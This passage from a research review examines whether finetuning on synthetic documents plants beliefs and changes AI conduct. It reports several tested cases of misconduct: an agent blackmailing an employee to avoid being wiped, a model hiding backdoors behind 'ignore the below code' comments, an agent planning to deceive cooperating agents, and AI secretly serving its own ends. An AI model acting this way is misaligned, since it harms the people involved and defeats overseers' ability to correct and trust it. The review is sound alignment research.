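They did this for 70 relations in eleven models. Before finetuning, they also measured how well a simple linear classifier could read each original answer, such as the continent, from the model's activations. Across the relations, this readability correlated with success at 0.87 to 0.92, depending on the model. The model's ability to state the original answer correlated less strongly with success, at 0.63 to 0.74, and much of that correlation was because answers the model could state also tended to be readable. The study doesn't show that readability causes success, and it covers facts about things such as towns and companies. But it suggests a way to test the hypothesis about existing concepts. A developer could measure how readable honesty is in a model's activations before training the model on documents about honesty, then see whether the measurement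 predicts the effect of the training.

### Why the same process produces false inferences

A model that links new facts to their consequences can also link unrelated facts. In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained five open models on statements about invented people who each lived in one of five cities. The data also gave the language spoken by a fifth of the people, and the models had to infer the language of the rest. The researchers then replaced the true pairings of city and language with arbitrary ones, such as living in Paris and programming in Java.

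Every model ranked the correct answer at or very near the top for the true pairings. Results for the arbitrary pairings varied more, but the models learned many of those too. A model that had learned only that the answer was one of five colors, for example, would give the correct color an average rank of 2. The models did better than that in 17 of 20 combinations of model and arbitrary pairing.

Huang and colleagues trace both results to the preference for a low nuclear norm that also appears in the analysis of reversal. Suppose a model learns that Alice lives in Paris and speaks French, but learns only that Raul lives in Paris. As with the married couple, the norm is lowest when the missing link, from Raul to French, is as strong as the three known ones, so training favors the conclusion that Raul speaks French. The calculation is the same if Java replaces French, so training also favors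 linking Raul to Java.

The result depends on the model storing these weights as a product of two matrices. If it stores them as a single matrix, training instead minimizes the square root of the sum of the squared weights. With weights of 1 for the known links and x for the missing one, this equals √(3 + x²), which is smallest at x = 0, so the model learns nothing about Raul's language.

The full proof, for a one-layer model, also shows how few examples are needed. If m people appear with both facts for every n who appear with only one, the correct inference scores higher than each alternative by at least the smaller of 1 and √(m/n), on a scale where training requires a lead of 1. One complete example for every four incomplete ones therefore guarantees a lead of 0.5. Developers may therefore need to watch for incidental regularities in training documents. If every document about a candid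 assistant also portrays it as apologetic, the model may learn to connect the two traits.

### Does a push give the model a goal?

To follow the Marlow rule of disclosing an error before correcting it, the model must recognize its error and then act in that order. A constant push toward candor would not be enough, and it might make the model more forthcoming in every conversation, including those where it has made no error or should keep something confidential.

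However, a fixed vector can produce conditional behavior if the rest of the network makes its effect depend on the input. In the trigger task, Wang and colleagues always added the same vector at the last token, yet the model took risks when the trigger was present and avoided them otherwise. They suggest that the vector changes which earlier tokens the last token attends to, so it picks up information from any trigger present. When they restored the original model's attention queries at that token, the effect disappeared. Refusal seems to work differently, since Cheng and colleagues found that freezing all attention scores during steering reduced performance by only 8.83%.

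The trigger result gives developers only limited reassurance, because the training data demonstrated the condition by including examples both with and without the trigger. This task, where the learned behavior was conditional, was also the only one in which the model could not report what it had learned with either the adapter or the vector.

Without such contrasting examples, the scope of a learned behavior may depend on things that have little to do with its purpose. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, finetuned two models on four behaviors, including a habit of mentioning goblins, under 15 system prompts. The habit spread widely when the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant". The more a prompt shifted the model's activations from their default state, the more the behavior tended to stay confined to that prompt, with a correlation of 0.72 in one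 model and 0.59 in the other. An assistant should disclose errors regardless of how closely its instructions resemble those used in training.

Training can also change what a model says without changing what it does. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports that synthetic documents about topics such as factory farming changed models' sentiment on directly related questions but not their behavior on other tasks. Finetuning on liberal or conservative conversations did affect this kind of behavior.

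Even a push that affected every relevant action would not show that the model uses the concept to plan. Training might make an assistant more candid in each reply without giving it honesty as a goal. An assistant with that goal might also keep a record of its changes to a client's accounts so that it could explain them a month later, and it would choose another method if it learned that nobody could read the record. Wang and colleagues' hypothesis allows for such planning, because a concept that feeds many later computations might also feed planning. But their tests asked for single answers, such as a choice between two options or the name of a city, so they don't show whether the model plans with the concept.

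Large gains in performance can also come from shallow changes. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train steering vectors that reproduced much of the improvement from full finetuning on reasoning. The vector in the last layer worked mainly by making the answer more likely to begin with a word such as "To" or "Step".

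## How deeply do models believe facts planted by synthetic documents?

A shallow change to a model can greatly change its test score, so researchers who plant facts in models have had to find ways to measure how deep the change goes. They have found that after training on enough documents that treat a false claim as true, a model will often apply the claim in tasks that never mention it and defend it in an argument. The training mostly fails to have this effect when the claim flatly contradicts what the model had already learned about the world.

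### Planting a fact step by step

Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, describe the procedure that later studies have built on. (This is Rowan Wang's team at Anthropic, not the group that studied steering vectors.) One of the false claims they planted is that bakers should heat the oven to 450°F for a cake, instead of 350°F, and use frozen butter in the batter. The claim goes through these steps:

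1. The researchers supply a detailed description of a world in which the claim is true and 450°F is the ordinary temperature for cakes.
2. They condense the description into key facts, such as the oven temperature and the frozen butter.
3. For each key fact, a language model lists kinds of document that might naturally mention it, such as textbooks or news articles.
4. The model turns each kind into specific plans, perhaps a textbook chapter on preheating.
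5. It writes several documents from each plan.
6. It criticizes and rewrites each document, removing placeholders such as "[Name here]" and any accidental statement of the true fact.
7. The researchers finetune the target model to predict the documents token by token, as if they were more pretraining text. They usually use about 40,000 documents.

None of these documents shows an assistant answering a question about cakes. Wang and colleagues first reported that the revision step greatly strengthened the planted belief, but corrected this two months later. Because of a bug, the model writing the drafts had not been given the world description, so some drafts contradicted it. With the bug fixed, revision strengthens the belief only modestly.

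They say a model "believes" a claim if it behaves consistently with the claim in a wide range of contexts. This is a loose standard. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?*, which replicates some of their results, argues that measurement is the core problem, because language models have a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than crisp beliefs that are easy to check.

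For some planted facts, whether a model seems to believe them depends on the test. After training on documents about an inverse-cube law of gravity, Claude 3.5 Haiku used that law to solve a physics problem. But when Wang and colleagues showed it descriptions of that law and the real inverse-square law and asked which was true, it chose the real one.

In another test, they planted the claim that human reviewers always skip code that follows a comment such as "ignore the below code". When told to hide backdoors in its code, the model sometimes added such comments, although it almost always rejected the claim when shown both versions. A claim can therefore guide a model's actions even if the model rejects it on reflection. The documents weren't necessary here, since stating the claim in the prompt also worked.

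### Using the fact in other tasks

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, developed a fuller set of tests. They call the property they measure belief depth, and they divide it into generality, robustness and internal representation. Their main experiments planted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, and compared three ways of doing so:

- Prompting. Claude wrote 20 persuasive system prompts (standing instructions placed before a conversation) for each fact, and the researchers used the most effective one.
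- Direct weight editing. A method called AlphaEdit changes the stored link between a subject and an object, for instance from cake baking and 350°F to cake baking and 450°F.
- Synthetic document finetuning, with 40,000 documents about the fact mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

To test generality, the researchers gave the models tasks in which the fact mattered but the prompt didn't state it. For the cake fact, a model might have to write code for a smart oven, advise on safety in commercial kitchens, or estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. The last task takes several steps of reasoning, because the model has to infer that hotter ovens wear out sooner and so need more maintenance. Another model judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one, and skipped answers that didn't clearly fit either.

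Prompting and document finetuning both made models use the planted facts in such tasks, except for the most implausible facts. One planted fact was that traders unconsciously place orders at prices set by the Fibonacci sequence. When asked whether a finance degree should require psychology courses, a model given this fact recommended them and cited the invented research.

Weight editing mostly failed. A description of a world contains many connected claims, and the editing method AlphaEdit needs each one as a short sentence with a compact subject and object. Some sentences, such as "The amendment passed by 52%-48%", have too little context for the model to connect them to the rest of the description. If a sentence includes more context, the edit attaches to a representation of the whole phrase rather than of the subject.

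The variety of the documents mattered more for these indirect tasks than for direct questions. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied how many different prompts they used to generate them. Models trained only on paraphrases of the world description answered direct questions about the fact roughly as well as the other models, but applied it much less often in indirect tasks. In the chatbot experiment, paraphrases were enough for the model to make some use of a description. These results suggest that models apply a fact widely only if the training documents use it in many settings.

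In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, naming respected people and institutions in the documents made little difference to how deeply models believed the planted facts. Krasheninnikov and colleagues did find that models rely more on definitions with a reliable tag, but their training data contained evidence that the tag was reliable, whereas nothing in Slocum and colleagues' documents showed that respected sources were more often right.

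Planting a fact can also change too many of a model's other beliefs, or too few. *What happens when you train models on false facts* tested how planted facts affected related beliefs in models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. The smaller model changed those beliefs in the expected direction but also changed control beliefs that should have stayed the same. The larger one mostly left the control beliefs unchanged but didn't always update the related ones.

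### Holding on under challenge

A prompted model may use a fact only because it was instructed to. Slocum and colleagues therefore told the models that they had just been finetuned on something false, and instructed them to answer from common sense and first principles. One planted fact was that Kansas voters had approved a 2022 amendment removing abortion protections from the state constitution, by 52% to 48%, when in reality they rejected it. With these instructions, the prompted model gave the true result, but the model trained on documents still answered that the amendment had passed, "according to verified information".

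Models trained on documents also usually kept their planted beliefs when asked to find the errors in a text that assumed the beliefs were true, and when another model argued against the beliefs for four turns. In these debates, they often tried to persuade the other model. Prompted models abandoned their beliefs much more often.

More reasoning didn't help models recover the truth. Slocum and colleagues had Qwen3-32B think for up to about 1,200 tokens and told it to look for contradictions. In one case it wrote that 350°F is common advice for cakes but still settled on 450°F. The model changed its position during its reasoning at most 10% of the time. They suggest that reasoning training may not reward models for questioning what they firmly believe, so a future model trained to question its beliefs might behave differently.

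The planted beliefs were much weaker against outside evidence. When a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the true fact, many models abandoned the false one. But a search result supporting the false fact swayed the original model about as strongly, even though that model had learned the true fact. The test therefore measures how much models defer to search results as well as how firmly they hold the planted belief. An agent that regularly reads the web could still lose a planted belief quickly.

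Planted facts that contradicted basic knowledge stayed brittle. The model trained on the inverse-cube law used it in physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. Slocum and colleagues could partly predict such failures from the probability that the model assigned to the false answer before training, which explained close to 60% of the variation in success on most tests. Using more distinct documents also strengthened belief in implausible facts. For the claim about code comments, cutting the number from 40,000 to 2,000, with the same amount of training, reduced belief on open-ended questions from 80% to 50%.

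### What a truth probe measures

A truth probe is a simple classifier that uses a model's activations to estimate whether the model represents a statement as true. To build one, researchers give the model statements known to be true or false and record the activation vector for each. The simplest probe, which Wang and colleagues used on Haiku, takes the difference between the two averages,

w = (average vector for true statements) − (average vector for false statements).

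The probe gives a new statement with activation vector x the score w·x and classifies it as true if the score is above a threshold. Slocum and colleagues used logistic regression, which also produces a direction and a threshold but chooses them to separate the examples as well as possible.

*What happens when you train models on false facts* cites earlier experiments in which shifting a model's activations along the probe's direction changed which statements the model evaluated as true, so the direction isn't arbitrary. However, a probe picks up anything that differs between its true and false examples. Suppose activations had only two entries, one for truth and one for familiarity. If the true examples averaged (2, 2) and the false ones (0, 0), then w would be (2, 2), and the threshold halfway between the averages' scores would be 4. A false statement that appeared in thousands of training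 documents might have the vector (0, 3). It would score 6, so the probe would classify it as true even though its truth entry is zero.

Slocum and colleagues trained their standard probe on 200 simple statements, such as whether an airline is a company, and applied it to the planted facts. A fact passed only if the probe classified the false answer as true and the true answer as false. Most facts outside the most implausible group passed with synthetic document finetuning, but they also passed with prompting. Prompted models readily dropped the same facts when challenged, so this probe evidently can't distinguish a firm belief from a claim the model has adopted for one conversation.

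A stricter version, which they call adversarial probing, tries to find any direction that separates planted falsehoods from truths. They planted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B, added 20 facts that they had not planted, and trained probes on 59 of the 60 topics to classify the remaining one. The true planted facts were there to stop a probe from succeeding merely by detecting synthetic text. The results follow the plausibility of the facts:

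| Kind of false fact | Example | Belief when challenged | Detected by adversarial probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Mostly held | None |
| Event before the training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Mostly held | 2 of 5 |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly held | All |
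| Egregious error | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law | Often gave way | All |

The first row is weak evidence that documents can replace knowledge, because the model had no knowledge of these events to replace. The original model often already found the false versions more plausible, since the researchers had chosen surprising real events. The three undetected facts in the second row are stronger evidence, because they contradicted something in the training data.

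Even if a probe can detect a planted fact, the model may still believe it. Slocum and colleagues found that one adversarial probe relied on features for false statements and hypothetical scenarios, but also on features for how normal or conventional something is. Their synthetic documents used words of surprise far more often than ordinary web text does, so the probe may have partly detected that style. The hypothetical features are more worrying because they suggest that the model might represent some planted facts as hypothetical.

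### Facts supplied in the prompt

Synthetic document finetuning requires a separate training run for each new set of facts. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a single model to believe any fact placed in a specially tagged part of its prompt. They finetuned Qwen3-8B on documents about many false facts, with the relevant fact in the tag before each document, and then tested it on new facts.

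An answer counted as belief only if the model acted on the fact and never cited the prompt as its source, even in its reasoning. On simple questions, 9% of the original model's answers met this standard, compared with 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. Some of this increase comes from the rule against citing the prompt, because the original model sometimes accepted the fact but mentioned where it came from. In a smaller experiment, the original model went along with the supplied fact 30% of the time, but it did so without mentioning the source only 8% of the time.

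Beliefs planted by the new method held up better under pushback than those from prompting the original model, but worse than those from ordinary finetuning on synthetic documents about the one fact. In each test conversation, the user asked whether the model was sure, then claimed that authoritative references stated the opposite. The researchers ran eight conversations for each of 25 facts and required the model to assert the fact at the start and after both rebuttals.

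Reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for using the fact without naming its source narrowed this gap but didn't close it. It also made the results harder to interpret because, as Sutradhar and Roger acknowledge, the model may only have learned to stop mentioning the tag.

They therefore looked inside the model with a Jacobian lens, a tool that translates activations in the middle layers into the words they make more likely. In the original model, words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared often in the lens's output when the prompt supplied a false fact. In the trained model, they were about as rare as for true facts. But they appeared more strongly when a false statement was in the prompt without the tag than with it. At least part of what the model learned was therefore to suppress its internal response to false statements inside the tag.

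The same study found that models given ordinary synthetic document finetuning on a single fact lost much of their ability to tell real people, places and things from invented ones, while the model trained to use the tag kept most of it. Planted beliefs may therefore appear deep partly because the finetuning makes models less skeptical in general.

### Belief or role-play?

A model trained on 40,000 documents about hot ovens might not believe them. It might have learned to role-play a character from a world where they are true, or to use the planted fact only in certain contexts. Slocum and colleagues tested the role-play explanation in several ways.

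Researchers told the original model to pretend that a false fact was true. It kept up the pretense well on ordinary questions, but gave the false answer much less often when they also told it to scrutinize its reasoning. It also often abandoned the false fact in situations where a wrong answer would cause real harm. Models trained on synthetic documents held to the false fact more firmly in these situations when it was a subtle error or concerned an event before the training cutoff.

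The researchers also trained the model on conversations that began with an instruction saying that the facts were false and that the model had to pretend otherwise. Without the instruction, the model no longer gave the false answers, so it had learned to give them only when told to pretend. In contrast, when ordinary synthetic documents began with a notice that they were synthetic and meant to make models believe something false, the notice weakened belief only in the egregious facts.

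These are good reasons to doubt that the model is knowingly pretending, as it would if a prompt had asked it to, but they don't rule out a role that finetuning has made permanent. A model prompted to pretend can detect when that instruction conflicts with something more important. A finetuned model may have no comparable conflict to detect, so it could play the same part through every debate and warning. Wang and colleagues suggest a harder test: finetune the model itself to distinguish planted facts from true ones, and see whether it can learn to. Adversarial probing approximates this test and takes less compute, and most of the planted facts failed it.

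Planted beliefs persist across some changes of context but not others. Slocum and colleagues found that beliefs planted with English documents also appeared in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, and that adding up to ten distracting clauses to a question did not weaken them. These beliefs are therefore probably not just reflexes triggered by particular English words. But the gravity model applied one law when solving problems and another when checking a text, and a search result could overturn beliefs that had withstood argument.

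The training recipe also deliberately ties the planted facts to a context. Each synthetic document begins with a fixed marker, which the model sees but isn't trained to predict, and the researchers mix ordinary web pages into the training data. Without the marker and the web pages, models tended to bring up the planted fact in unrelated conversations. With them, a model can learn the fact but bring it up mostly in text that follows the marker. The model still shows the belief in ordinary use, but the belief depends partly on how the researchers set up the training.

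### Beliefs about users

In most of these experiments, the planted fact changed how the model pursued an aim it already had. A model that believes in baking at 450°F is still trying to write a good recipe. Slocum and colleagues acknowledge that they tested isolated facts and not values, and documents about values might work differently. Beliefs about people fall somewhere between isolated facts and values, because what a model expects of people can affect how it treats them.

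In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-32B on four sets of about 12,000 documents describing how people use AI assistants. The sets covered the same tasks and settings but differed in the users' main motive. Users mostly wanted to help others in the prosocial set and to exploit others in the antisocial set. The other two sets described people pursuing their own legitimate goals or simply getting a task done. Each copy came to endorse the account it was trained on, and a truth probe built on the original model scored that account as more true than the others.

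The researchers then had the models play a trust game. The model starts with $10 and chooses how much to send to another player. The game triples that amount, and the other player decides how much to return. The model could see ten of the other player's past exchanges, which were either generous or exploitative. In some versions a random device with the same record decided the return. These are the average amounts sent:

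| Who decides the return | Past exchanges | Prosocial model | Antisocial model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | Generous | $8.60 | $7.30 |
| A user of an AI assistant | Generous | $8.60 | $3.70 |
| A random device | Generous | $8.90 | $9.00 |
| A person | Exploitative | $4.30 | $0.08 |
| A random device | Exploitative | $5.40 | $7.19 |

The antisocial model's distrust was directed at people, especially the group its documents described. If it had been reluctant to send money in general, it would also have sent less to the device. Both models sent nothing after only three exploitative exchanges, but the prosocial model became more generous after seven more, and it is unclear why. When they had no record of past exchanges, both models sent more than the original model did, even though the antisocial one reported less trust in people on a questionnaire.

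As expected, the prosocial version of OLMo-3.1-32B, a second open model, sent a stranger the most ($3.40), followed by the original ($2.30) and the antisocial version ($1.10). The antisocial version again sent more to an exploitative device ($3.50) than to an exploitative person ($1.50), but the prosocial version sent the device even more.

The planted beliefs also affected how models interpreted ordinary requests and how they cooperated. The antisocial Qwen model attributed bad intentions to 78% of harmless requests, compared with at most 2% for the other models. In a simulation where five agents shared a limited resource for up to 12 months, Kumar and colleagues placed one antisocial agent among four reference agents. All 15 groups exhausted the resource early. With one prosocial agent instead, 14 of the 15 groups lasted the full period.

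The models' stated beliefs shifted even when antisocial documents made up only 1% of the training tokens. This matters because AI companies publish reports on misuse of their products, and future models will probably train on some of those reports.

Distrust may not explain everything the antisocial model did. In every run of the resource simulation, the antisocial agent privately planned in the first month to mislead the others. An agent that only expected to be exploited might take its share early or refuse to cooperate. Deceiving the group resembles what the documents describe users doing. The model's beliefs still shifted when the researchers rewrote the documents to suppress descriptions of how AI assistants behave, so it probably wasn't just copying an assistant it had read about. But it could have learned from thousands of accounts of exploitative people that exploitation is a normal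 way to act.

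## Does training on documents about good AI conduct change conduct?

Training on documents about well-behaved AI can change how a model behaves, but the size of the effect varies widely between studies. Anthropic used such documents and stories to cut a model's rate of blackmail in a test from 65% to 19%. OpenAI trained a model on roughly as much text about well-behaved AI and found little benefit except on questions that closely resembled that text. These documents describe the conduct a developer wants from the model itself, unlike the planted facts about cakes or users.

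### AI systems facing a choice

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training on the web's many accounts of dangerous AI makes models behave worse. It compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on similar text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, which showed AI systems behaving well for one model and badly for the other.

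The test had 4,174 questions, each offering a good action and a misaligned one, meaning an action that serves the AI's own ends against the wishes of the people responsible for it. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own.

For 2,671 of the questions, the researchers generated thousands of documents each, including news articles, lecture transcripts and film plots. In each document an AI faces a similar situation, chooses one of the actions, and has a stated reason for avoiding the other. The remaining questions came from textbook material on AI safety and had no matching documents. These are the rates at which the models chose the misaligned action:

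| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without | Questions with matching documents, after assistant training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

For the last column, all four models received the same finetuning on conversations and the same DPO, and the prompt described the model as helpful, honest and harmless.

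The documents about aligned AI worked even on questions they didn't cover, so the model had not simply memorized answers. But those questions share a format and a theme with the ones the documents did cover, so a model could do well on both by learning that an AI in this kind of dilemma takes the cautious option. Tice and colleagues also tried two collections of fiction, including public-domain novels rewritten to give the characters a kind AI companion, and these did far worse. They acknowledge that the main documents may have worked mostly because they resembled the test. A commenter on the online version of *Alignment Pretraining* made the same guess.

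The documents about misaligned AI made the model slightly worse at first, but after assistant training it chose the misaligned action less often than the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier for later training to target. When they added these documents only near the end of pretraining or just after it, the harm lasted, and the models still chose the misaligned action 42% to 43% of the time after assistant training.

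The benefit of the good documents persisted through further training on 1.9 million conversations about multiple-choice questions and Python. But all four models became broadly misaligned after finetuning on harmful medical, financial or sports advice, and the good documents did not consistently protect against this.

OLMo-2 7B, a more capable open model of similar size that was not trained on these documents, chose the misaligned action 8% of the time with the same prompt, compared with 9% for the model that was. Better ordinary training can apparently do as well on this test. The test only has models choose between two listed actions, and none of the four models went through reinforcement learning.

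### Teaching Claude its constitution

Anthropic used documents to fix a failure in an agent, a model that carries out tasks with tools such as email. In the test scenario, the agent reads a company's email and learns that an employee, Kyle, is about to wipe the agent and is having an affair. Some Claude 4 models threatened to expose the affair unless Kyle cancelled the wipe.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, attribute this mainly to a gap in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of conversations without tools. They argue that in an unfamiliar setting, the model fell back on what pretraining had taught it to expect of an AI in a dramatic story. As evidence, they cite a related test in which Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

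If that explanation is right, changing the model's expectations about AI should change its behavior. To test this, the researchers trained a base model on 14 million tokens of fiction about AI systems that act in line with Claude's constitution, then finetuned it on ordinary conversations so that it could work as an assistant. The model misbehaved significantly less than one that had not been trained on the stories, even though the stories were not written to resemble the test scenarios.

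The larger collection consisted of documents about the constitution itself. Claude wrote these in many forms, such as blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts, then revised them and scored them for consistency with the constitution. Claude was also told to write some neutral and critical documents, since real writing about a constitution would not all be favorable. Training on a mixture of more than 300 million tokens, including some stories, reduced the blackmail rate from over 60% to 25%, and larger collections worked better than smaller ones. The best reported result, a drop from 65% to 19%, came from a large collection that emphasized positive stories.

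One set of about 12,000 stories showed characters setting boundaries, handling self-criticism and staying calm in hard conversations, and narrated what they thought and felt. Adding these stories to the other documents reduced misbehavior by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether the psychological themes mattered or whether any stories about kind, ethical AI would have worked as well. The characters may not need to be AI systems. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that assistants pick up traits from human characters in short stories. It uses arbitrary traits, such as a helper's habit of bringing up bees when told not to do something, so that the stories are clearly the source.

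Kutasov and colleagues compared documents with conversations by turning each document into an exchange in which a user asks about the assistant's values and the assistant answers with the document's content. Models trained on the documents recalled the constitution better and invented less about it than models trained on the conversations. The researchers suspect that a model trained on unfamiliar claims in an assistant's voice may partly learn that assistants make things up. The advantage of documents was small on open-ended questions about values. These tests measure what a model knows and says, so they don't show that documents change conduct more than conversations do.

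Models that recalled the constitution better also blackmailed less. Kutasov and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had somewhat internalized the text, but the models had read different amounts of it, and more reading could separately improve recall and reduce blackmail. The models still answered differently when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe.

Kutasov and colleagues then tested whether the benefit would last through reinforcement learning. They applied reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness to four versions of a small Claude model, three of which had been trained on the constitutional documents. Those three kept their advantage, and the researchers conclude that the two kinds of training work well together. This is good evidence that the documents' effect can survive reinforcement learning with a similar aim. The researchers do not claim that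 training on the documents would stop a model from learning to cheat in an environment that rewards cheating.

Anthropic has used these methods in every Claude model since Opus 4.5, but it improved other parts of its safety training at the same time, so the better behavior of those models can't be credited to the documents alone. One of the other changes added conversations in which Claude gives thoughtful advice to users facing ethical dilemmas. These conversations are demonstrations with reasons rather than declarative training, and 3 million tokens of them reduced misbehavior as much as 85 million tokens of demonstrations modeled on the test.

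### OpenAI's mostly negative result

OpenAI took its documents directly from Tice and colleagues. It started with a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of its earlier reasoning models, and trained three versions: one on 230,000 documents about aligned AI (about 340 million tokens), one on the same number about misaligned AI, and one on neither. OpenAI then taught all three to reason, using finetuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and other questions with checkable answers. It left out safety training because it could have hidden or distorted the effect of the documents.

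On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the model trained on aligned documents scored best of the three and the one trained on misaligned documents scored worst, as expected. The differences were smaller than in the original study, and smaller still on questions without matching documents. All three models also scored much higher overall, which left less room for the documents to improve their scores.

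The order did not hold in more realistic tests. OpenAI ran seven sets of chat tests, including one built from real ChatGPT conversations that tend to provoke deception. On five, the model trained on documents about aligned AI and the model trained on documents about misaligned AI behaved about equally well. On a sixth, which poses difficult trade-offs about human well-being, the model trained on documents about misaligned AI did better. In the agent tests, which included coding problems that a model can pass only by cheating, the average scores of the three models were statistically indistinguishable.

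In the remaining chat test, a version of the blackmail scenario, the model trained on the aligned documents did behave better than the one trained on documents about misaligned AI. The two companies therefore disagree less about blackmail than their overall conclusions suggest. OpenAI objects that such an improvement is weak evidence of how a model behaves elsewhere.

OpenAI's second set of documents also reveals a problem in the other experiments, because it shows that documents in which AI systems behave badly can improve conduct too. Both models trained on documents about AI behaved at least as well on every chat test as the model given no extra documents, and both did substantially better on blackmail. OpenAI suggests that training on documents about failures of either kind makes the issue more salient to a model, which may then learn good behavior faster. Consistent with this, Tice and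 colleagues' model trained on misaligned documents ended up better than their ordinary one.

Anthropic compared its document-trained models with a model that was not trained on the documents. Part of the fall from 65% to 19% could therefore come from training on so much text about AI ethics, regardless of the conduct it describes. Researchers could measure how much by training a third model on equally long documents about AI systems that violate the constitution.

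### Positive traits in Gemini

Results from Google DeepMind fall between these. In *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, McDougall, Conmy and Nanda (2026) trained Gemini 3 Flash on invented emails, blog posts, research papers and forum threads about a Gemini with certain good traits. They also trained it on conversations that demonstrated the traits, to compare and combine the two methods.

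The researchers chose tests that differed from the demonstrations, which were single exchanges. In one test, Gemini played a therapist while another model played a client with escalating delusions and tried to get the therapist to endorse them. In another, an auditing model had five turns to make Gemini violate a trait and could change its approach as it went. In two more, Gemini had tools and a reason to misbehave.

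The demonstrations improved behavior on all four tests. The documents improved it on most of them, and often added to the benefit of the demonstrations. The documents were much better than the demonstrations at teaching Gemini to name the traits when asked about important values. But early versions of the document-trained model could name more of the traits and still failed to show them reliably in conversation, which puts them at the recall step of the six-step list, short of action.

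The researchers needed many weeks of work to get any benefit from training on documents, and the training frequently damaged the model's other abilities. The training went better when they started from a pretrained model rather than a finished assistant, and when they planned each document around a trait, an action that shows it, and why the action shows it. They also removed stock plots, such as a character who criticizes Gemini and then suddenly realizes that Gemini was right. They did not test most of these changes separately, so their account of which ones helped is largely informed guesswork.

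One of the team's worries is that if nearly every document in a collection about good conduct shows a model displaying a trait in a situation that calls for it, the easiest thing for a model to learn is to display the trait all the time. The team saw this happen with demonstrations, where examples of asking for clarification, each reasonable by itself, taught the model to ask for clarification even when the question was "What is 1+1?"

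### Why the results differ

The four studies differ in almost everything that might matter:

| Study | What the documents contain | Model | Later training | Main tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues | AI systems choosing well in specific dilemmas | 6.9 billion parameters, trained from scratch | Conversations and DPO | Multiple choice |
| Kutasov and colleagues | Claude's principles and the reasons for them, plus stories | Claude Haiku and Sonnet models | Conversations, then in some runs reinforcement learning for harmlessness | Agent scenarios and questions about values |
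| OpenAI | Tice and colleagues' dilemmas | About the size of o4-mini | Reasoning training without safety training | Multiple choice, chat and agent tests |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini showing good traits, with reasons | Gemini 3 Flash | Conversations, with or without demonstrations of the traits | Long hostile conversations and agent scenarios |

The content of the documents may explain the difference in results. A model that reads about an AI refusing to deceive its developers may learn what to do in that dilemma, whereas an explanation of why deception is wrong could apply to many others. OpenAI suggests trying documents about a model's written principles instead of scenarios. But Tice and colleagues' documents also give reasons, and nobody has compared scenarios with explanations by training the same model on each.

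Anthropic directly tested whether including reasons helps, but in demonstrations rather than documents. Training on responses in which the assistant merely avoided misconduct reduced misbehavior from 22% to 15%, while training on responses that also reasoned about the ethics of the situation reduced it to about 3%. It is unknown whether reasons make as much difference in documents.

Documents about conduct can also contain examples of it. Tice and colleagues' documents describe an AI making a choice, and Anthropic's could quote Claude or include sample conversations. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* found that replacing such examples with general descriptions weakened the effect on rules that later training did not demonstrate. Some of the success credited to descriptions may therefore come from the examples inside them.

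The amount of training text probably doesn't explain why Anthropic and OpenAI got different results. OpenAI says 340 million tokens may have been too few, but Anthropic saw a large effect with a similar amount, and some effect with 14 million tokens of stories. The two companies used different base models, though, and one may need more text than the other.

Later training is a more plausible explanation. Anthropic's reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behavior, while OpenAI's rewarded correct answers to technical questions. No study has compared the two methods on the same document-trained model, but *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* provides direct evidence that the kind of later training matters. It found that documents influenced choices much less when reinforcement learning replaced finetuning on examples. Reasoning training might also have improved OpenAI's models enough to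 hide the documents' contribution, since scores on nearly all the chat tests rose during reinforcement learning, even without safety training.

The effects of training on a small set of documents can disappear quickly. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 documents that treated animal welfare as a normal part of good decision-making. The model scored 77% on a test of compassionate reasoning, compared with 40% after training on questions and answers with similar content. The comparison favors the documents because they supplied about 27 times as many relevant tokens. The advantage disappeared after further training on 5,000 unrelated examples. The effect that Tice and colleagues found survived much more subsequent training, perhaps because their model was trained on billions of tokens of documents about good AI conduct, but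 no experiment has isolated the reason.

Researchers also disagree about when to introduce the documents. To test timing, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, inserted short comments into about 10% of a model's pretraining documents. In each comment, an assistant reflects in the first person on the surrounding text in light of a constitution, so the comments demonstrate conduct more than they describe it. Some models were trained on the comments throughout pretraining, and others on the same comments only at the end.

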